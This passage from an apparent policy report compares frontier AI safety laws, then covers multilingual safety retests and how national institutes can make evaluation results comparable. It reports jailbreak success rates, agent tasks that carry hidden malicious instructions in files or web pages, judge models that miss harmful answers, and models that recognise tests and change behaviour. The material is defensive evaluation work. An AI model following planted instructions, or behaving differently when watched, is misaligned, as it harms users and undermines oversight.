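The company that does the extra training may not be the original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which for Model A means more than 10²⁵ operations. The Korean draft notice refers to a "substantial modification", a term that BSA says the notice doesn't define. A customer that brought a model within Article 32 by modifying it would take on all the duties, even though it might know little about the original training data. BSA wants the customer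 to be responsible only for risks from its own changes. That seems reasonable, although someone would still have to be responsible for the model's other risks.

Korean law can also apply to Model A. If a Korean bank let it decide on loans without human involvement, the system could count as high-impact AI, because the guidelines described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* cover loan screening. In January 2026 the government said that no domestic service yet qualified as high-impact, according to Asia News Network.

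A foreign developer may also need a representative in Korea if it has total revenue above 1 trillion won, revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in Korea, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. At 1,400 won to the dollar, revenue of $600 million is 840 billion won, below the first threshold. The second is about $7 million, so an AI company of this size would probably exceed it. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to assess compliance before they launch in Korea, which is good advice for all five regimes.

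### What one framework must contain

The European code requires two main documents: a company-wide Safety and Security Framework, and a Model Report that applies the framework to one model before release. The state laws have a similar pair, a "frontier AI framework" and a transparency report, so a shared document is feasible. A useful tool for this is a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another.

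The state column below follows the ten subjects that the three state laws list in almost the same words. The Hiroshima column refers to version 2.0 of the OECD's reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct on advanced AI. It is a voluntary questionnaire with seven themes, and an organisation can draw on its own safety framework to answer it.

| Subject | EU Code of Practice | State laws | Hiroshima 2.0 theme | Write once? |
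|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of standards | No separate heading | How the company incorporates standards and best practices | No separate theme | Short American section |
| Risk thresholds | Risk tiers, with reasons for each | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Risk identification and evaluation | Yes, with extra European risks |
| Mitigations | Measures planned for each tier | Measures based on the assessments | Risk management and information security | Yes |
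| Decision to proceed | Criteria for deciding that the risk is acceptable | Review before release or extensive internal use | Risk identification and evaluation | Yes |
| Outside assessors | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | How the company uses third parties | Risk identification and evaluation | Mostly |
| Security of weights | Security goal and measures to meet it | Protection of unreleased weights | Risk management and information security | Yes |
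| Incidents | Process for tracking and reporting | Process for identifying and responding | Organisational governance and incident management | Process yes, deadlines no |
| Responsibility inside the company | Named responsibilities and resources | Governance that ensures the company follows the framework | Organisational governance and incident management | Yes |
| Internal use of models | Part of assessment over the model's life | Separate item, including models that evade oversight | No separate theme | American section |
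| Updates | Review at least every 12 months | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | No separate theme | Yes, using the stricter steps |
| Tests between full assessments | Trigger points for lighter tests | Not listed | No separate theme | European section |
| Forecasts | When the company expects to reach the next risk tier | Not listed | No separate theme | European section |
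| Marking of AI content, research and wider social benefit | Not part of the framework | Not listed | Three separate themes | Separate Hiroshima answers |

Most of the core can therefore be the same text. For the hypothetical developer, one chapter could explain how it tests for biological misuse, which result would trigger stronger safeguards, who can stop a release and how it protects the model's weights. The developer should write this chapter to the more demanding standard on each row. California and New York list the same subjects, but the bill printed by the New York State Assembly (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each one, and California's law lacks those words. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks as identical, but a vague paragraph that satisfied California might not satisfy New York.

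The thresholds need more care than the table shows, because a developer that wrote them only around the American definition would leave out harmful manipulation and attacks directed by human hackers, which European risk tiers must cover. The European risks include nearly everything on the American list, so it is easier to start with the European thresholds and mark which ones also meet the states' requirements.

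Publication rules also differ. The states require a developer to put its framework on its website. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Under the European code, the developer gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy and publishes a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. One document can serve both purposes if the developer decides paragraph by paragraph what the public may see.

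There is also a legal reason not to put everything in one public document. New York can penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own" framework by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois has the same maximums. If the developer publishes its European promises as part of its New York framework, New York could penalise it for breaking a promise the state never required. The sensible arrangement is a common core with a European annex and an American annex, each stating which models and laws it covers. Anthropic went further in December 2025 and published a compliance framework for SB 53 separately from its voluntary safety policy.

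Some paperwork is purely local. New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts every two years, while the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires one every year. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format and will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to take stock of what they have already written for California and New York. This will save work but will not be enough to comply. The state laws let a developer rely on designated federal rules for some duties but have no such provision for European documents. A developer would also need a separate submission for Korea, because Article 32 requires companies to send their risk management results to the minister.

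### What the Hiroshima reports add

The Hiroshima framework sets no numerical thresholds for compute, revenue or harm, and it covers companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, so it doesn't help in deciding which laws apply. It is useful for comparing companies' descriptions of their practices. Version 2.0 combines tick-box answers with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and compare how they carry it out.

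Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, compared with 25 published in all of 2025, according to Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD redesigned the form partly to attract smaller companies. The increase suggests that a simpler form helps, although growing attention to AI safety could also explain it. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027.

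The submissions are better evidence of what organisations say they do than of what they do, although Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues describe them as evidence of how organisations put their commitments into practice. A company could tick "adversarial testing" after six months of work by specialists or after an afternoon of trying questions from a list, and it also writes the accompanying explanation itself. A regulator can use a Hiroshima report to decide what to ask a developer, but should not accept it in place of the underlying test results.

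### Does one regime become the world's default?

A developer facing all these rules might follow the strictest set everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect", because companies have often applied European rules to products they sell worldwide. Christoph, more cautiously, thinks European AI requirements will spread if they are standardised, compatible with other systems and cheaper to follow than separate arrangements for every country. On this view, clarity and cost matter more than strictness. He also expects the effect to be strongest in countries that import AI, since countries with their own AI industries may prefer to develop their own evaluators.

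The two-model example supports him. The EU is the only regime that clearly covers both models, and its list of risks is the broadest, so the developer must do most of the compliance work for Europe anyway. Once it has paid for a biology test, it has little reason to run a worse one for California. The possible penalties also support his view. The AI Act's maximum fine, at 3% of turnover, would be roughly $18 million for this company, while the maximum under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to Chambers.

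Legislators outside the EU have not copied its compute threshold. Korea chose 10²⁶ operations, although the EU had already chosen 10²⁵. New York replaced its own test with California's, and Illinois followed, so any default among American states is California's. That default may have started with companies, since California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. This suggests that the European and American documents are similar partly because both drew on company practice.

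Meta refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. This is evidence against the code as a universal default, but Meta is still bound by the Act, which applies whether or not a company signs the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the part that matters for a safety framework.

Other companies have delayed products or offered Europe a different version. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU months later than in the United States, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, and Apple delayed several AI features there, citing European competition law. These cases show that a large company will treat Europe as a separate market if the rules seem burdensome enough. They are weaker evidence about safety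 frameworks, because the disputes mostly concerned privacy and competition, and the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. Withholding a feature from one region is also easier than maintaining two ways of testing the same model.

The default-regime argument is fairly strong for testing and documentation, where doing the work once is cheaper, but weak for thresholds and definitions of harm, which legislatures still choose for themselves. A developer should expect to reuse its evidence widely and to keep checking which laws apply. Australia will provide the next test of the argument. The ZDNet Korea journalist 김 (2026) reports in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* that the Australian government has announced plans for compulsory independent evaluations, incident reports and a new regulator, but has not yet decided which companies the law will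 cover.

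## Testing safeguards again in another language and legal setting

A developer that knows which laws cover its model still has to show that the model's safeguards work in the countries concerned, but most of its evidence will come from tests in English. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, developers made voluntary commitments that include multilingual evaluations. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls these commitments the first of their kind but notes that they are not binding.

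### The procedure

A Korean regulator might have a British set of English prompts that test whether a chatbot will help with crime. The regulator would learn little from running the prompts through translation software and counting the refusals, which would take an afternoon. A proper retest has six steps.

1. Choose the harms that matter under local law and drop the rest. Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a set of test prompts based on government rules, helps by sorting its prompts by jurisdiction. One of its categories, disrupting social order, comes only from Chinese rules.
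2. Adapt the prompts. A translator carries over the meaning, and someone who knows the country then changes the names, institutions and idioms.
3. Write down what counts as an acceptable answer under local law before anyone sees the answers.
4. Run the model several times with the same settings, and record its version and which filters were on.
5. Have at least two native speakers grade a sample of the answers independently.
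6. Compare their grades with those of the judge model, a language model that grades answers automatically. If the two agree closely enough in that language, the judge model can grade the rest.

For biology tests, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends graders who know both the language and the science. It also calls for a baseline in the target language. To measure how much a model helps a Korean novice, testers must know how far the novice would get with a Korean web search. The pass mark should also allow for how strictly the country controls biological materials.

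### The Network's ten-language exercise

In early 2025, every member of the Network except the United States took part in a trial of much of this procedure. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the trial tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

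The participants started with 699 English prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Another 148 concerned privacy, and there were 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The participants produced over 6,000 translations in nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Both are now old, so the exercise is better evidence about how to test than about how safe current models are.

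Human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Other languages generally scored slightly below English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. In the Japanese team's tests, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The Korean team found 98 cases in which an attack worked only in Korean and 29 in which it worked only in English. But on privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language on one model and 14 points below on the other. Because English is not always the safest language, a regulator shouldn't treat English results as the upper limit for other languages.

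### Prompts that lose their point

One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy", so the request became closer to a school exercise than a crime. A helpful answer that would be a failure in English would therefore be reasonable in Malay. Translators also had instructions to leave proper names unchanged, but Vij and colleagues later listed English names among the limitations because they turn a translated prompt into a mixture of two languages.

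Adapting prompts more freely also has a drawback. In a later exercise, the Hindi team replaced M-Pesa, a mobile payment service used in Kenya, with Airtel Money, and some references to international bank account numbers with UPI, an Indian payment system. This made the tasks more realistic for Indian users, but they were no longer quite the same tasks. Small choices of wording can matter a great deal. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri in which safety judgements in twelve Indic languages changed sharply between translations.

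A perfectly translated test prompt can still fail for legal reasons. One of the Cantonese prompts was meant to test whether a model would help a user infringe copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers under the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot died in 1965, and Canadian copyright in his work expired 50 years later, on 1 January 2016. A model could therefore have printed the whole poem without infringing copyright in Canada. A refusal would have looked like a pass even though it was excessively cautious.

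In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, the poem is protected until the end of 2035 and the prompt still works. Native speakers may not notice a problem like this, so a local lawyer should read the prompts as well.

### How far to trust the judge model

Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers would like a judge model to grade most of the answers. In the ten-language exercise, the judge model's grades differed from human grades on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Farsi, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. The rate was 5% or less for each of the other four languages.

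The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. One user asked whether a lock of somebody else's hair would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the sample needed and suggested consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user.

Politeness norms also caused errors. Flat refusals can seem rude in Farsi, so models often gave an explanation before refusing or only offered a legal alternative. The judge missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. Culture doesn't explain all of the judge's errors, because it also missed a Kiswahili refusal that opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

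The overall disagreement rate can hide the errors that matter most. The details the Japanese team published show this for 400 answers from each model.

| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, accepted by the judge model | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable to people but rejected by the judge model | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on whether answers were acceptable | 90% | 95% |
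| Share of unacceptable answers that the judge missed | 49% | 63% |

The judge missed nearly two-thirds of the second model's unacceptable answers despite an agreement rate of 95%. A high agreement rate is easy to reach when most answers are harmless, so a regulator should ask what share of the unacceptable answers the judge caught in each language.

The human grades also have weaknesses. The Japanese team notes that graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have pulled their grades towards those verdicts and made the judge look better than it was. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. The procedure therefore needs at least two graders, and the results should include how often they disagreed.

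Using more judge models helps a little. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) had two newer models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, regrade the same answers to check for bias in the original judge. This can reveal one judge's bias, but not a mistake they all make, such as giving too much credit for a warning.

### The same problem with AI agents

The Network ran another exercise in July 2025, this time on agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. One strand covered cybersecurity, and the other covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The second strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In 93 tasks, the user asked for something malicious, which a safe agent would refuse. In 38, the request was harmless, but a file or web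 page contained a hidden malicious instruction that the agent should ignore. The other 25 were harmless requests that an agent could handle badly, for example by emailing private data to the wrong person.

The average pass rate was about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. One judge model disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Some language teams report higher figures, such as the Hindi team, which puts one judge's disagreement rate at 44% for fraud and 52% for leaks, perhaps because the team also counted disagreements over the type of failure.

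These judges made mistakes in both directions, which could cancel out. The Japanese team compared one judge's pass rates with human grades for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passed by people | Passed by the judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request, hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request that carries a risk | 25 | 17 | 17 |
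| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The human graders and the judge gave the same overall pass rate, 56%, but disagreed on at least 30 tasks. The judge was too lenient with agents that helped criminals and too strict with agents that faced a hidden instruction, and comparing only the overall pass rates would have missed these errors.

An agent can also pass a safety test because it is incompetent. The weaker model's pass rate on the data-leak tasks was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that graded the Farsi answers doubts that the model was more aware of the danger in Farsi. The team saw many more failed attempts to use tools in Farsi, and suspects that the model was worse at following the hidden instructions. If that is right, the model will become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improves.

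*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) tries to separate a model's preferences from its language skills. It measures which of several prepared answers the model gives the highest probability, instead of asking the model to write one. This removes the problem of garbled grammar, but it doesn't show what a real user would receive.

### How much of a gap is chance?

With only 156 tasks per language, chance can noticeably affect the measured pass rate. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.46 and *n* = 156, the margin is about 8 percentage points, so a measured rate of 46% is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 54%.

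A comparison between two languages is even less certain, because both rates have a margin of error. If the two samples are independent, the margin on the difference is larger by a factor of √2, or about 11 points. The stronger model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of 9.7 points that could be noise. Its gap between English and Telugu was about 25 points, which is almost certainly too large to be noise.

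The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter. In fact, the Network took them from eight collections, mostly public ones, and adapted many of them.
- The result of one task says nothing about the next. Similar tasks tend to pass or fail together, which makes the true margin wider.
- The graders are right and the translations are equally good. If not, extra tasks will only give a more precise wrong answer.

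The grading assumption is doubtful even for English. The main findings give the stronger model's English pass rate as 57%, while the French and Korean teams give it as 60%. This three-point difference is as large as some of the gaps between languages.

Comparing only the highest and lowest of nine scores exaggerates the differences between languages. Even if a model were equally safe in every language, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 12 points by chance. The actual gap was about 24 points for the stronger model and 21 for the weaker one. Something besides chance probably contributed, but it may have been the translations rather than real differences in safety.

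The tasks were the same in every language, so a better method is to compare the results task by task. The Korean team published counts for 239 English-Korean pairs. Both versions passed in 62 pairs and both failed in 118. In 50 pairs only the English version passed, and in 9 only the Korean version did. If language made no difference, those 59 mixed pairs should split roughly in half. A split as uneven as 50 to 9 would happen by chance less than one time in a million.

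That figure somewhat overstates the evidence. There were 156 tasks, so the 239 pairs must include both models, and two models' results on the same task are not fully independent. But chance would be a poor explanation even with half as many pairs split the same way, so the gap in these data, 47% against 30%, is very likely real. We can't tell from the counts whether weaker safeguards or a worse translation caused it. The Korean team also noticed that agents often went straight ahead in Korean where they would have asked for confirmation in English.

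Both exercises relied on a single run for their main results. Repeated runs would reduce the error that comes from a model answering the same prompt differently each time, but only more tasks would reduce the rest. Reducing the margin of error on the gap between two languages to 5 points would take about 760 tasks in each language, unless the testers compared results task by task.

### Signs that a retest has gone wrong

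Most of these failures leave traces, provided that the testers publish more than an average score.

| What went wrong | How it shows in the data | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Literal or inaccurate translation | Different models all change their behaviour on the same few prompts | Have a second translator put those prompts back into English |
| Wrong legal assumption | Local graders dispute the prompt itself, or call a refusal unnecessary | Ask a local lawyer whether the request is illegal |
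| Indirect refusals | The judge model counts far fewer refusals than people do | Read the answers that the judge marked as "no refusal" |
| Lenient judge model | Nearly all its errors are unacceptable answers that it accepted | Count the share of unacceptable answers it missed |
| Poor language skills | A high pass rate comes with failed tool calls, gibberish or irrelevant answers | Score competence separately from safety |
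| Single run | Individual results change when the test is repeated | Run every language several times |

Testers should also check which language the model replied in. In one Japanese test, 62% of the answers were in English. One model answered 50% of its Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. A "Cantonese" score may therefore measure safeguards in other languages, although a Cantonese speaker can still learn something about the product from an English answer.

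### Results on newer models

Tests of models released since then suggest a smaller gap, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. *AIR-BENCH Live* covers 14 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, with 670 prompts in each of English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. It scores answers from 0 for full compliance with a harmful request to 1 for a refusal. Excluding two models with perfect scores, the average across all four languages was 0.03 below the English average. This understates the drop because the four-language average includes the English prompts, and the average for the other three languages alone was nearly 0.04 below English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to about 0.49 in the other languages. Two DeepSeek models did slightly better outside English.

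A single judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded everything, and Naphade reports no check against human graders. This is especially worrying for Japanese, where the Network's judge model did worst. Another language model produced all the translations, so the benchmark also omits most of the work of adapting prompts.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a clearer gap in one open-weight model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but gave 35 to the 375 translated versions in five other languages, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the five languages had between 5 and 8 unsafe answers, and those differences are too small to show which language is riskiest. The study also could not determine how much of the gap came from translation faults or from errors in the automatic grading.

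GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got the only two perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* because their companies' moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. In the Network's agent exercise, the Canadian team found that Granite Guardian, a small filter model, flagged about 99% of the Telugu fraud prompts and 96.5% of the data-leak prompts as harmful. This suggests that a filter can sometimes make up for safeguards that are weak in a particular language.

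But neither result includes how many harmless questions the filter would block, so a filter that blocked everything would score just as well. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. A Korean regulator would need both tests and a set of harmless Korean questions that the product should answer.

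## Making test results comparable between national institutes

Two institutes can test the same model in the same language and still report different scores. Even if they use the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, each institute has to write the instructions to the model, pick worked examples, and choose which tools the model can use. Each also decides how much text the model can produce, how many attempts it gets, and who or what grades them. The model itself can vary too, because some hosting companies run a compressed copy that is cheaper but may be less capable.

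Most of these choices are defensible. But a Korean regulator who receives a score of 40% from London and 48% from Singapore cannot tell whether one team made an error or both tested well and made different choices.

### The 2024 pilot exercise

The Network's members ran into this problem the first time they tested a model together. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. They used two testing packages, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore. The scores below come from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

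| Institute | GSM8K (accuracy) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% at first, 96.2% after debugging | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

GSM8K is a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The teams shared code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that they had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of the reasoning. A model that runs out of space halfway through a correct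 calculation gets no credit for it. Once the teams had removed these differences, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one. The British score was 1.6 points below the American one, which could be due to different examples or to chance.

SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to catch models that make something up. Its F1 score combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall (*R*), the share of the right answer that the model gives: F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The teams deliberately used different prompts. The American team put extra work into its prompt and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team, a gap that wasn't caused by a bug. The British score is a better guide to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what a determined user could get. Because the American team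 changed both the instructions and the reasoning, the results don't show which change helped.

The published scores don't separate Inspect from Moonshot either, so readers can't tell from them how much the software alone matters. The members also acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning good models all score too close to the top to be told apart. Saturation hardly matters when the aim is to check procedures. An easy test may even be better for this, because if two teams get 96% and a third gets 90%, the third team knows to look at its code.

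One lesson the members discussed was pre-registration, in which teams agree on their methods in writing before they see any results. Another was to test a model with several prompts and report the range of its scores instead of a single number.

### Which settings moved the scores

The pilot teams found some of their differences by accident. In the cybersecurity strand of the Network's 2025 agent exercise, participants looked for such differences deliberately by changing one setting at a time. Britain led the strand and ran the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The United States did not take part, but the others used its software for one of the benchmarks.

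Seah and colleagues report results for two openly released models, which they call Model E and Model F, on two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. Both benchmarks consist of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text in a practice computer system. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. The standard setup gave the agent ten attempts per puzzle, 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), and tools for running Python programs and Bash commands.

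| Setting | What the teams tried | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Intercode and Cybench | Model E solved 67.5% and 10.5%; Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2% |
| Temperature | Five values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E lost about 39% of its Intercode score between the lowest and highest; Model F changed little |
| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Prompt | Two alternatives to the standard prompt | Falls of up to 5.7 points on Intercode, but no significant effect overall |
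| Tools | No Python tool, or no Bash tools | Slightly lower scores, but no significant effect overall |

The choice of benchmark affected scores far more than any setting did. Two institutes could publish "cyber scores" for Model E that differed by 57 points only because they had chosen different puzzles.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Model F may have been steadier because it also had settings that ruled out very unlikely words, which Model E lacked. The same temperature therefore did not have the same effect on both models, and an agreement between institutes to "use 1.0" would not have made the two tests equivalent. (The summary of key findings in the exercise's report swaps the two models on this point, but its detailed results agree with the table.)

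Model E used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Doubling the limit barely helped, because the model had mostly been using its tokens unproductively, so the high rate of running out was not good evidence that the limit was too low. A much lower limit, however, would have reduced the scores. When the analysts recalculated the results under smaller hypothetical limits, they found that extra tokens kept improving the scores until the limit was somewhere short of a million, after which they brought little benefit.

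The number of attempts can change the reported score, depending on how testers combine them. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. One institute might report the average success rate, while another might count a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, the first institute would report 30% and the second about 97% from identical transcripts.

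Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of such faults, such as a missing file or a service error, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle's instructions named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues note that the puzzles could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have made both models look less capable than they were.

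The small effects in the table are not enough to show that most settings can be left alone, because the teams tested only two models, had wide margins of error, and had first aligned their setups. The GSM8K gap in the pilot came from details that nobody had thought to align. Seah and colleagues suggest testing settings on a few tasks for each model, allowing more tokens than the model can put to use, and checking that every task is possible.

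### What to fix and what to report

*Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, recommends that evaluators always use the same criteria and graders to grade answers. How far they should standardise the way they get answers from the model depends on the purpose of the test. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so using the same prompt for both can understate what the second model can do.

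This rule is mainly for comparing models, versions or dates. Two institutes that want to check each other's score for a single model need to align almost everything. The table applies the rule to both cases.

| Setting | To check another institute's score | To find the most a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and scoring rules | Fix | Fix |
| Grader, whether a person or a judge model | Fix | Fix |
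| Way of combining attempts | Fix | Fix |
| Model version and host | Fix | Fix the version, report the host |
| Prompt, examples and temperature | Fix | Tune for each model, then report |
| Token limit | Fix | Set it high, and report how often the model reached it |
| Tools | Fix | Provide all that the tasks need, then report |
| Safeguards on or off | Fix | Report, with the reason |
| Testing software | Report, with the version of the code | Report, with the version of the code |

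Software is in the "report" column because two institutes that run identical code and get the same score have shown only that the code gives the same result twice, including any errors caused by bugs. Agreement between Inspect and Moonshot would be better evidence. It makes sense for the teams to match everything first, so that they can find their errors, and then for one of them to rewrite the test independently.

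### The Network's guidance, step by step

The guidance is voluntary and covers automated tests of models, in which software or a judge model grades the answers. It assumes that evaluators are using tests someone else wrote.

An evaluator starts with an objective, such as comparing several models or assessing the risk that criminals will misuse one, and then defines exactly what the test should measure. For example, "the ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is specific enough to test, unlike "scientific ability". The evaluator then looks for a benchmark that fits the definition, reads some of its questions, and checks that it is neither too easy nor too hard. A human score on the same questions helps show whether a model's score of 10% is poor or strong. The Network warns that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, which may not be what they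 set out to measure.

The next step is the protocol, which is the full set of procedures for the test. It should allow comparisons, resemble real use and keep costs under control. These aims can conflict, because the most realistic prompt for one product may be useless for comparing it with another.

The main advice on elicitation is to keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the final score. Otherwise the evaluator may choose a prompt that suits those particular questions and overstates the model's ability. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests two to five questions for initial exploration, 70 to 80% of the total for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score, though it says the absolute number of questions matters more. A team with 200 questions might use 4, 150 and 46. For a score near 40%, the usual margin of error is about 14 points with 46 questions, compared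 with 7 points with all 200.

If a benchmark has no ready-made split, each evaluator makes its own, so two national institutes could both follow the guidance and still publish scores on different questions. They should agree on the final set in advance.

Evaluators should also keep full logs of the model's answers and the judge model's decisions, together with the settings, model version, host and code version. In the pilot, the teams could not have explained the GSM8K gap from the scores alone.

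Evaluators debug a test as they run it. The Network advises them to start with small runs and to read transcripts for problems, such as a model finding the answers online, or recognising that it is being tested and changing its behaviour. Evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, in case the host is running a degraded copy. This is a good way to catch a broken setup, but independent testers should use it carefully, because a team that keeps adjusting its test until the result matches the developer's score is no longer checking that score.

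### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards, AI agents, or tests of a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. It leaves out human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it. It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret results.

These are large gaps for a safety regulator. In the British biology test, for example, the guidance would help institutes in London and Seoul get the same score on a set of written questions, but not find out whether novices do better with the model than with a search engine, whether a filter would stop them, or what score should cause alarm. Even the Network's own language and agent exercises mostly fall outside the guidance's scope. The Network defends this scope on the grounds that new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. Its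 members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

The Network built its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the American agency published in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document follows the first two closely, adds advice on elicitation for third-party evaluators, and has no equivalent of the third. NIST's draft also covers agents, so an institute that wants a complete procedure needs both documents. The Network was still citing the draft in July, and any changes in a final text could make the two documents inconsistent.

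Researchers at Princeton University criticized NIST's draft, commenting that accuracy is necessary but not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a main objective. The Intercode results support this view, because an average score does not show how many puzzles a model solves only some of the time. NIST's companion report, AI 800-3, uses data from 22 models to show how evaluators can often estimate uncertainty more precisely.

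NIST has also begun to fill the gap on human uplift. In November 2026 it released a draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), with comments due by 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term now also used in the name of the NIST centre responsible for this work. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) calls the former Center for AI Standards and Innovation the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

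### Points of agreement and open questions

Before it wrote the guidance, the Network published eight points on which its members agreed. The UK AI Security Institute set them out in February 2026:

1. Every evaluation needs a clear objective, chosen in advance.
2. Evaluators should explain their methods so that others can, in principle, repeat the work.
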